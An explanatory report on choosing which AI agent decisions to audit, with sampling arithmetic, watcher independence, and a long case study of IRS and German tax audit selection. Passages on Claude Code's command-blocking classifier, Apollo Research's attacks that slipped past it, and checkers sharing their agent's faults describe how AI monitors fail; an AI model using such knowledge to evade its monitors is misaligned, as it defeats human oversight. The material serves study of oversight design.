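# Which AI decisions to audit, and who should check them

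## Why not every decision can be checked, and how cases are chosen

A decision audit checks, after the fact, whether a single decision or action was correct and permitted. Tax offices, banks and grant agencies audited decisions long before they used artificial intelligence, and they always had more decisions than their auditors could check. AI agents widen this gap because they can work all day at a speed no reviewer can match. An agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out over several steps, such as running code, changing records, sending messages or making payments.

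Organisations respond in two main ways. Some have human reviewers check the decisions that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm, instead of picking cases at random. Others set up a watcher, a second system that checks what the agents do and flags or blocks some of it. The first approach depends on how well the organisation chooses its cases, and the second on whether the watcher is independent of the people and systems it checks.

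### The limit on human review

Singapore's official guidance on agents starts from this shortage of reviewers. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced the first edition at Davos on 22 January 2026, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the guidance, published a fuller edition in May after more than 60 companies had commented. In that edition, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It also warns of two weaknesses in human overseers.

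Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many warnings or requests for approval that they stop reading them closely. Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked reliably so far. A better agent may well raise fewer alerts, which would reduce alert fatigue, but its good record also gives reviewers more reason to stop looking. Passi and Singh argue on these grounds in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

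Software companies have some of the best data on review because their tools record who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%.

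Reverted changes did not become more common, but He and colleagues warn that reverts are a coarse measure and miss slower damage. The data also come from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so it is probably near the extreme. The evidence from public code is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code. Changes with traces of AI authorship had a lower rate of human review than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished once the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than with whether an AI wrote it.

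Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has data on how carefully people review an AI's actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among people who click through these prompts all day. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people notice dangerous ones, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or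 more prompts.

Anthropic ran this study to support a product that replaces the prompts with an automatic check. Its testers also worked in a mock environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people working on their own code might do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to either factor. Consistent with that decline, Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, against 3% of single-command requests. People do seem to push back when the question is larger and comes less often.

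Properly reviewing even one case can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. An auditor who skips the log and checks only the answer can miss errors. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies but used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, the result fell within the permitted margin, so the error was visible only in the steps. The testing advice in a starter kit that Singapore's IMDA launched in October 2026 covers both whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, as The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reported.

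IMDA's answer to the shortage is to ration human attention. It advises organisations to require human approval at a few kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as edits to sensitive data or final decisions in medicine or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions and payments;
- behaviour out of the ordinary, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- whatever the user has chosen to approve in person, such as purchases above a set sum.

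It also tells organisations to audit the approvers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how fast they respond. A low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, but it may equally mean that the agent is good. Organisations can distinguish between the two by planting a bad case, of the kind Anthropic used, and checking whether the approver rejects it.

### From risk factors to a risk score

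Reviewers who can't check every decision need a way to rank them. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists five factors under each. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can reach outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and with the complexity of the task. It also rises with exposure to outside systems that may carry hostile instructions, with reliance on an agent that another company supplies or runs, and with the complexity of the whole system, for instance when several agents interact. The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave Parliament a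 shorter list in October 2026: the sensitivity of the data and systems, the agent's degree of autonomy, and how severe and how remediable the harm would be.

IMDA does not prescribe a formula for combining the factors. The usual one multiplies the two sides:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{probability of error} \times \text{loss if the error occurs}$$

If an agent that pays invoices gets 1 in 2,000 wrong, at a cost of $40,000 per error, its expected loss is $20 per decision. An agent that summarises meetings might get 1 in 50 wrong at a cost of $50 per error, for an expected loss of $1. The payment agent should be reviewed first, even though it errs forty times less often. Reversibility reduces the expected loss, because an error that someone can undo the next morning costs little. In practice, few organisations know these probabilities, and many instead grade likelihood and severity from 1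 to 5 and multiply the grades. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but the product is not an expected loss, and it can give a frequent nuisance the same score as a rare disaster.

One of IMDA's case studies shows a company doing this by category. Before using an agent for internal IT requests, Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent settles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent makes a diagnosis and an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. The audit's value depends on how the reviewer picks the cross-section,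 which the case study does not explain.

To choose which of ten thousand password resets to open, a reviewer needs a signal that varies from case to case, such as the sum of money, a departure from the usual pattern, or the system's own confidence. A score for a type of work is the same for every case of that type. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) analyses rules that use confidence. Each decision has a score between 0 and 1, which may be the model's stated confidence or the rating of a separate AI verifier. The auditing rule must keep the long-run share of errors that escape review below a target while auditing as few decisions as possible. But the auditor learns whether a decision was wrong only by auditing it. If the model is confidently wrong about some class of cases, and reviewers skip confident cases, they never get the evidence that could correct the score.

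### Three purposes and three ways to choose

An organisation may audit to find and correct errors, to estimate how common errors are, or to deter people from causing them. Guidance on oversight often doesn't distinguish between these purposes. Each requires a different way of choosing cases, and a sample that works well for one can be nearly worthless for another.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, 100 of them seriously wrong, and the staff can review 2,000. If they choose at random, each decision has a 0.2% chance of being reviewed (its selection probability). The reviewers find an average of 0.2 of the 100 errors a year, and in about four years out of five they find none.

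Now suppose that a risk score puts 60 of the 100 errors among the top 20,000 cases. Reviewers who draw their 2,000 cases at random from that group check a tenth of it and find 6 errors on average, thirty times as many as before. If the score also ranks cases well within the group, they find even more by starting at the top and working down. The best rule for finding errors is therefore to review the cases with the highest expected harm first. But the 40 errors outside the top group are missed every year, for as long as the score ranks cases the same way. About 1,994 of the 2,000 reviews also still find no error, because errors are rare even among high-scoring cases.

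The same sample is a poor guide to how common errors are. Six errors in 2,000 reviews is 0.3%, and a manager who applied that rate to the whole million would report 3,000 errors where there are 100. A random sample avoids this mistake but needs to be large. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks all come back clean is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. By the rule of three, if $n$ random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. So 2,000 clean checks show only that the rate is below 0.15%, which could still mean nearly 1,500 serious errors in a million decisions. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean checks, or fifteen years of this organisation's budget. Common failures take far fewer checks to detect. If a quarter of all cases were wrong, 17 random checks would catch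 at least one with 99% probability.

Auditors can get an honest estimate out of an uneven sample, provided they know each case's selection probability. They weight every audited case by one over that probability:

$$\text{estimated number of errors} = \sum_{\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\text{selection probability}}$$

A case with a 10% chance of selection appears in a tenth of all possible samples and counts as ten when it does, so on average it counts as one. The same holds for every case that has some chance of selection, which makes the estimate unbiased, meaning right on average. But a case with no chance of selection never appears, and no weight can make up for that. In the example, the 6 errors from the top group each count as ten, which gives an estimate of 60. Repeated samples will keep giving estimates around 60, with no sign that 40 errors are missing.

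Giving every case some chance of review solves this problem. Suppose the reviewers check 1,500 of the top 20,000 cases and draw the other 500 at random from the remaining 980,000.

| How the 2,000 reviews are spent | Errors found, on average | Weighted estimate of all errors (true figure 100) | Chance of a check for a low-scoring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.2 | 100 on average, but zero in four years out of five | 0.2% |
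| All from the top 20,000 | 6 | 60 on average | none |
| 1,500 from the top, 500 from the rest | 4.5 | 100 on average, but usually near 60 | 0.05% |

The mixed plan finds a quarter fewer errors but gives an unbiased, though very rough, estimate. Each error found among the 500 sampled low-scoring cases would count as 1,960 errors, and in about 98 years out of 100 the sample would contain none. Even if all 500 are correct, by the rule of three the error rate among all low-scoring cases could still be as high as 0.6%, or nearly 5,900 errors. A small random share can therefore reveal that a risk score has gone badly wrong, but it is far too small to confirm that the score is right.

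Adding predictions can make an estimate from a sample of audits more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this when testing AI agents. A model first predicts the outcome of every case. Humans then audit a sample, drawn so that every case has a known chance of selection above a fixed minimum. The weighted differences between the predictions and the audit results are used to correct the average prediction. The estimate is more precise when the predictions are good, but it remains unbiased even when they are wrong, because its validity depends on how the sample is drawn, which the auditor controls. The paper recommends human audits of this kind as the default wherever there is a budget for them, with a panel of AI judges as a secondary check.

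That guarantee no longer holds if the system under audit makes the draw. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents had to send about 1% of requests, or 0.5% in another version, to human review, regardless of their content. As the title indicates, the paper's conclusion about random choice by such agents is unfavourable. An ordinary random-number generator outside the agent costs almost nothing to run and gives the auditor a known selection probability.

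Deterrence works on whoever stands to gain from a wrong decision. That might be a claimant who pads a claim, or a team that lets its agent skip a slow but compulsory step. Let the gain be $g$ if nobody checks, the loss be $F$ if a check catches the offender, and the chance of a check be $q$. Cheating has a negative expected payoff when

$$(1-q)\,g - qF < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{g}{g+F}$$

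With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $9,000, the chance of a check must exceed 10% to deter the offence. The random plan gives every decision a 0.2% chance, which deters only those who would lose more than 499 times what they could gain. The formula holds only if a check always catches the offence. If reviewers miss half of the offences in the cases they check, the necessary chance of a check doubles.

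A deterrent plan therefore sets the highest selection probabilities where the gain is large relative to the penalty, and it gives everyone some chance of being selected. Risk-based sampling with a sharp cut-off is a poor deterrent. Once people learn that no one examines claims below $5,000, they can file for $4,900 and pass as low risk. Tax agencies, which face people who study their habits, commonly mix risk-scored and random selection. Deterrence also requires someone who feels the loss. An AI agent pays no fine when an auditor reverses its decision, so the penalty has to affect the people who deploy and configure it.

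### Watchers and their independence

A watcher relieves the shortage of reviewers by checking everything that passes through the channel where it sits. It can raise coverage, the share of all decisions that a check reaches, from a fraction of a percent to nearly all of them. IMDA's suggestions for real-time oversight include agents that monitor other agents. The automatic check in Claude Code is also a watcher. It uses a classifier to examine each command and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the human testers saw.

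The other 11% went through. A watcher has its own error rate, which someone has to estimate by auditing a sample of the actions it let through. The arithmetic above applies to that audit too. Anthropic also built the agent, the watcher and the comparison between the watcher and human reviewers. That doesn't make the 89% false, but an outsider would want to know how far the figure depends on Anthropic's own choices. The Business Times reported that Teo told Parliament that where the potential harm is greater, safeguards could include "independently verifiable evidence" that they work.

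A checker is independent if the unit it checks does not appoint, pay, direct or configure it, and the two do not share faults. Four questions make this definition more specific, and they apply equally to human auditors and software.

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it checks has a reason to go easy on that company to keep its business. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation can show that a firm is competent, but it does not by itself change who hires the firm or who can drop it after an unwelcome report.

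If checkers report only to the manager whose targets their findings threaten, that manager may not pass the findings on. The company that He and colleagues studied officially measured success by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Reviewers who held up a doubtful change therefore lowered a figure that their organisation had promised to double. The study could not isolate the target's effect on reviewing, but the target gave reviewers a clear incentive to let changes through, and the merged count did not show that human review was declining.

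**Who controls the checker's rules and records?** A watcher is not a real check on a team that can loosen the watcher's thresholds, switch it off or delete its logs. IMDA advises organisations to ensure that nobody can delete the record of an agent's failures. Control over the test material matters too. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, attacked Claude Code's watcher, it shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld another. Anthropic strengthened the watcher against the first set, and Apollo then retested it on the second. The watcher caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If Anthropic had held both sets, outsiders could not have told whether the watcher had improved generally or had only been patched against known attacks.

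**Does the checker share the faults of what it checks?** This question doesn't concern money or motives, and a checker can pass the other three and fail this one. Suppose an agent gets 1 decision in 100 wrong, and a checker misses a tenth of the errors in a standard test. If the agent's errors resemble those in the test, 1 in 1,000 of its decisions will be wrong and go undetected. If the agent and checker run on the same model and misread the same documents in the same way, the checker may miss nearly all of the agent's errors, leaving the rate close to 1 in 100, even though its test score is the same.

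One of IMDA's case studies shows how easily this can happen. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's files. A second language model judged each answer, partly by whether it agreed with the evidence the agent had retrieved. In early development, the agent made mistakes because some of the documents had expired. A judge that only compares answers with the retrieved evidence would pass one that accurately repeats an expired policy. Cyber Sierra fixed the problem by tagging the documents by version and expiry date, so that only current ones reached the agent.

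## Tax audits in the United States and Germany

Cyber Sierra's judge could not catch an error in the evidence it relied on. A tax agency has the same problem when it uses past audits to decide whom to audit next, because most past audits cover returns that already looked suspicious. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore also audits some taxpayers at random, and German law requires tax authorities to do the same. The US evidence concerns forms that people filled in, not decisions by an AI system, but researchers have had unusually full access to IRS records, so they can measure what each way of choosing cases gains and loses.

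### How the IRS scores returns

The IRS runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax and concentrate on returns that look wrong. The IRS carried out 780,627 of them for tax year 2014, or 0.53% of the returns filed (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*). Research audits are part of the National Research Program (NRP), which measures how well taxpayers comply. The programme groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an operational audit focuses on specific items. Research audits made up about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns.

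The IRS also uses the random audits to build a risk score, the Discriminant Function or DIF. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), written after a multi-year collaboration with the IRS, describes the process. Examiners correct the randomly chosen returns, and their corrections show which returns were wrong and by how much. The IRS fits the score to those corrections and then applies it to other returns. A return with a high score is more likely to get an operational audit. The IRS updates the score only with new random audits, not with the results of operational audits.

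DIF is a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical technique for telling two groups apart. In its textbook form, the score is a weighted sum of the figures on the return:

$$\text{score} = w^{\top}x, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $x$ lists the figures, $\mu_1$ gives their averages among returns that an audit changed substantially, $\mu_0$ gives their averages among the rest, and $\Sigma$ describes how the figures vary together. A figure gets a large weight if the difference between its averages in the two groups is large relative to its ordinary variation. The IRS keeps the details of its version secret.

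DIF is only one way of selecting returns for operational audits. Other programmes use simple rules, manual inspection or their own scores. The most important of these is the Dependent Database, which selected about three-quarters of the audited 2014 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for people with children. It uses the return, along with child custody and birth records, to identify claimants who may not be entitled to the credit, and it selects cases without a human reviewer.

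The random audits also help show Congress and the IRS the size of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the gap at an average of $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016 and a projected $688 billion for 2021, both based on IRS figures. The IRS picks operational audits for their likely errors, so it estimates individual under-reporting from the random sample instead.

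### Why a score cannot learn only from its own choices

As with the confidence scores described earlier, only an audit shows whether a case was wrong. Economists call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on audited returns estimates

$$E[\text{error} \mid x,\ \text{audited}]$$

when the agency needs $E[\text{error} \mid x]$, the expected error on any return with the features $x$. The two can differ for several reasons, and more data of the same kind does not bring them together.

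The simplest reason is that some types of return never get audited. Suppose a score puts the error rate at 30% among restaurants and 10% among online sellers, while the true rates are 30% and 40%. If the agency uses all 1,000 of its yearly audits on restaurants, it finds about 300 errors, as the score predicted, so every year's results look like a success. Retraining on those results confirms the 30% estimate and leaves the 10% estimate unchanged, because no online sellers were audited. Fifty random audits of online sellers would find about 20 errors and reveal the mistake.

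A subtler distortion arises when people choose cases partly on information the model lacks. IRS examiners inspect some high-scoring returns and pick those that seem most worth auditing. If they choose well, the audited returns are more likely to contain errors than unaudited returns with the same figures, and a model trained on the results will overestimate the error rate among the unaudited ones. Operational audits also concentrate on particular items, so a return with an error elsewhere may be recorded as correct.

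The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't answer in time. Elzayn and colleagues point out that people who don't answer may still be eligible. A score trained on these outcomes could learn to find people who don't answer letters, and its results would still look good because the IRS would keep disallowing their claims.

Random selection removes the bias that comes from choosing cases, but examiners can still miss hidden income. The IRS statistically adjusts its estimates for what examiners miss, and GAO reports that this nearly doubles the estimate of individual under-reporting, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS had not analysed the causes of the under-reporting that examiners missed. A score trained on random audits therefore predicts the errors that examiners find, and it may do badly on those that are hard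 to detect.

### Can one sample find errors and measure them?

Random audits take up examiners' time and burden many people who did nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues asked whether the IRS could use one sample of audits, instead of two separate ones, both to recover tax and to measure non-compliance. They treated the task as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns only about the options chosen. Each tax return is an option, and the reward is the extra tax found by auditing it.

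The researchers used the NRP's random audits for 2006 to 2014, with 500 features for each return. Since examiners had audited every return in this set, the researchers could hide the results, let a selection rule choose returns, and reveal the results only for those it chose. In each simulated year, the rule could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. The results arrived a year late, roughly as they do in practice, and the choices in the first two years were random to give the model data to learn from. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 different subsamples.

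They compared several ways of choosing which returns to audit. The greedy rule always takes the returns with the highest predicted payoff. A variant called ε-greedy does the same but picks a small share at random. Optimistic rules favour returns whose predicted payoff is uncertain, because the actual payoff might be high. All the rules used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the payoff.

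The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives every return some chance of selection and risky returns a higher one. The model first predicts the payoff $\hat r$ of each return. The method then turns the prediction into a weight, for example with the formula

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\hat r-\kappa)}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the predicted payoff of the last return that a greedy rule would have chosen. It sorts the returns into bins with similar weights, draws a bin with a probability proportional to its average weight, and picks a return at random within that bin. The setting $\alpha$ controls the compromise. Near zero it makes all returns almost equally likely, and a high value concentrates the audits on the riskiest. Because the researchers know every selection probability, they can apply the weighting described earlier and get an unbiased figure for the whole population.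 A minimum probability for each bin keeps the weights from becoming enormous.

| Selection rule | Tax recovered over the simulation | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
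| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Targeting audits more than tripled the tax recovered. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which removes the bias from the estimates, recovered about 5% less than the greedy rule, and the confidence intervals overlap. But its estimates had a standard deviation of 31%, so a single estimate can easily miss the true average by a third. Giving up another $1 million in revenue lowered the standard deviation to 24.5%, still well above that of a fully random sample.

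The method with the smallest typical error in this simulation, ε-greedy with a model, is biased. Its error is about 10%, compared with 15% for the random sample and 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, when bias and spread are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. Henderson and colleagues consider the model's estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. That is reasonable for a national statistic, but a company that wants a rough error rate for its agents might prefer the smaller typical error, provided it keeps some random audits to test the model against. Henderson and colleagues also suggest that a model might help reduce the spread while keeping the guarantee of an unbiased estimate, which is the aim of correcting predictions with weighted audits.

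The greedy rule probably looks better here than it would in practice. Its pool was a random sample of taxpayers whose make-up changed from year to year, so its audits still covered a fairly varied set of returns. The researchers warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough with a larger population and budget. Their simulation also doesn't account for taxpayers learning from the agency's choices and changing what they report.

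### A smaller random sample and less tested models

The random sample has shrunk since the years Henderson and colleagues studied. From 2010 to 2014, the NRP audited between about 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year. GAO puts the sample at about 4,000 returns for tax years 2017 and 2018, and 8,000 for 2019, when the IRS tested a new design alongside the old one. The sample fell to 1,500 for 2020, which IRS officials attributed to a pandemic backlog, and returned to 4,000 for 2021.

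The total for 2021 combines two samples, which the IRS now selects with the help of an AI model that scores returns by their risk and possible tax change. One sample has 1,500 returns drawn from the whole population. The IRS groups returns by how much it might learn from them about new kinds of error, then selects at random within each group, so every return has a chance of being chosen. The other sample has 2,500 returns that are more likely to have a large tax change. Auditing these may recover more money and teach the IRS more about high earners, but they do not represent taxpayers in general.

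With simple random samples, going from 14,000 returns to 1,500 would make the margin of error about three times as wide. The new design's grouping may reduce that loss of precision, but IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate more uncertain. Estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The old sample included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, and the new one has included fewer than 500. To compensate, the IRS is exploring ways to combine research audits with operational ones. That would add many cases, but they would carry the selection bias that the random sample is meant to avoid, which is hard to correct when the agency doesn't know how likely each case was to be selected.

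The IRS stopped using the old design after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. GAO found incomplete documentation and no plan for judging whether the redesign had worked. By August 2025 the IRS had completed most of the missing documentation and written an evaluation plan, according to GAO's updates, though part of the plan was still in development. Work on a process for validating the AI models was on hold in May 2025 because of competing priorities.

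Some of the IRS's newer selection models avoid the bias in past audit results by not learning from those results. They learn how the entries on current returns normally relate to one another and flag returns that depart from the pattern. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS from within the Treasury, examined these models in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). One model chooses among corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets, and people review its output before an audit begins. Another looks for risks in large partnerships. A third proposes the three most promising issues on an individual's return, and the IRS estimated that automating this step had freed 14 employees to do audits.

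A model that flags unusual returns may flag correct ones and miss a common form of cheating because it looks normal. Only audits can show how often each happens. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS could not readily show whether the models had improved its audits. The IRS had run pilots with random samples and tested the models on old audits, but only before it began using them. It had no specific data on audit results for the corporate model, and the first audits chosen with the partnership model were still open.

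TIGTA recommended feeding audit results back into the models. If an issue that a model flags repeatedly proves unproductive, the IRS could stop the model from flagging it. This would prevent wasted audits, but it would recreate the blind spot of the restaurant example: once the model drops an issue, the IRS gets little evidence that the issue has become a problem again. TIGTA also suggested looking at productive issues that examiners added on their own, which would partly address this. A random sample also covers issues that neither the model nor the examiners selected.

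The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendations on feedback and monitoring, subject to staffing constraints and expected Treasury guidance. Staffing has since become a larger obstacle. The personal-finance publication Money (2026) reported that the agency had lost nearly a third of its audit staff, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. Meanwhile, the number of AI applications in use rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126, according to *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*, a trade-press account of the GAO report by PYMNTS.

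### Which errors the score looks for

A selection rule that uses good data and predicts accurately can still pick the wrong people to audit if it predicts the wrong thing. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found a case of this when they compared the audit rates of Black and non-Black taxpayers, using about 148 million returns for 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. For each taxpayer they calculated

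$$\Pr(B \mid F,S,G) \propto \Pr(B)\,\Pr(F\mid B)\,\Pr(S\mid B)\,\Pr(G\mid B)$$

where $B$ stands for being Black, $F$ for the first name, $S$ for the surname and $G$ for the census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. The formula assumes that the three clues are independent of one another within each racial group, which is not strictly true. To test the results, the researchers matched taxpayers to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. The estimated probabilities tracked the true shares reasonably well.

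These probabilities don't reveal any one person's race, but they can be used to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the difference in audit rates. For the lower bound, a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which understates the gap because it mixes the two groups. The upper bound measures how steeply the audit rate rises with the probability. It overstates the gap because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income and other things that affect audits. The voter records supported both conclusions.

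By the lower-bound estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. The upper-bound estimate of the ratio was 4.7. Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but that explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others by the lower-bound estimate. The gap also persisted among claimants who had under-reported similar amounts.

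To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different selection rules on the EITC returns among nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. Two rules targeted the largest total under-reporting of tax, whatever its source. The other two targeted only overclaimed refundable credits (credits the government pays even to people who owe no tax). In each pair, one rule used a model's predictions, and the other used the true amounts, as a perfect predictor would. All four rules selected 1.45% of claimants for audit, the same share that the IRS audited.

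| What the rule looked for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average under-reporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total under-reporting, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total under-reporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

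Changing the target in the simulation reversed which group had the higher audit rate. The rates in the last row are very close to the IRS's actual audit rates. Public documents also describe the Dependent Database as a search for people ineligible for refundable credits. The researchers conclude that this choice of target is an important cause of the disparity. Their evidence is strong, although they could not publish the details of the real selection process.

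The two targets lead auditors to different kinds of error. The largest under-reporting among EITC claimants comes from people with substantial business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit. These people are disproportionately non-Black. Credit overclaims often involve a child who does not meet the rules, for example because the child did not live with the claimant for more than half the year. These errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, probably partly because of differences in family structure.

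The disparity depended on which dollars the model counted. For credit overclaims, the researchers found evidence that it did not depend on whether the model predicted the chance of an error or the number of dollars at stake. Prediction errors widened the disparity somewhat, since it was larger with predicted overclaims than with true ones. Birth records also lacked information about the father more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns, so the data for checking a claim were poorer for that group.

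GAO's *Tax Enforcement* reports that the IRS judges the Dependent Database mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing to correct. In the simulation, about 90% of the returns selected by either predictive rule had some under-reporting, so the two rules would have almost the same no-change rate, even though one found $10,164 per return and the other $5,952. The no-change rate can also make a better selection model look worse. TIGTA reports that when the IRS piloted another model, it found that the model would bring in more dollars per hour of audit work but also produce more audits with no change. The IRS has not decided whether to use it.

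Cost is the best argument for the IRS's existing choice. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $23 if the return has little or no business income, and about $370 if it has a substantial amount. Auditing the same number of people for total under-reporting would raise the cost nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but examiners with the right training are scarce, so in the short run the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants. Improper payments of the credit are also a political concern, and their rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*.

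The IRS largely accepted the finding. In May 2023, then-commissioner Danny Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of certain refundable credits, including the EITC. With fewer audits, fewer people wait months for a refund, but the ratio between the groups' audit rates may not change if the ranking stays the same. The IRS also said it would study whether it could check more business income by post, which would make the alternative target cheaper. GAO found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001, and reported that the IRS has been piloting a new scoring model.

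### Germany's minimum rules and the case for secrecy

In Germany the random sample is a legal duty. Since 2017, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*) has allowed tax authorities to use automated risk management systems to judge whether a return needs further investigation. Under section 155(4), they may then issue an assessment entirely by machine if nothing about the case calls for an official. The risk system therefore determines whether any human looks at the return before the assessment goes out. Section 88(5) says that the authorities should take administrative economy into account, and it sets four minimum requirements:

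- random selection must send a sufficient number of cases to officials for comprehensive examination;
- officials must examine the matters that the system flags;
- officials must be able to select cases for comprehensive examination themselves;
- the authorities must regularly review whether the system meets its objectives.

Under this wording, an official must examine a random case comprehensively but only the flagged matters in a flagged case. NRP audits are likewise fuller than operational audits because they go line by line. The random sample can reveal errors that the system has no rule for only if officials check each case in full.

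The statute does not specify how many cases are sufficient. An agency under pressure to use fewer staff could shrink its sample as far as the IRS did in 2020 and still argue that the sample was sufficient.

When officials can choose cases themselves, they can use knowledge that no data field contains, for example that a local business is obviously busier than its tax return suggests. This also protects against system faults that officials notice before the statisticians do. But a case picked on a hunch has no known selection probability, so the authorities have to keep such cases out of any estimate based on the random sample.

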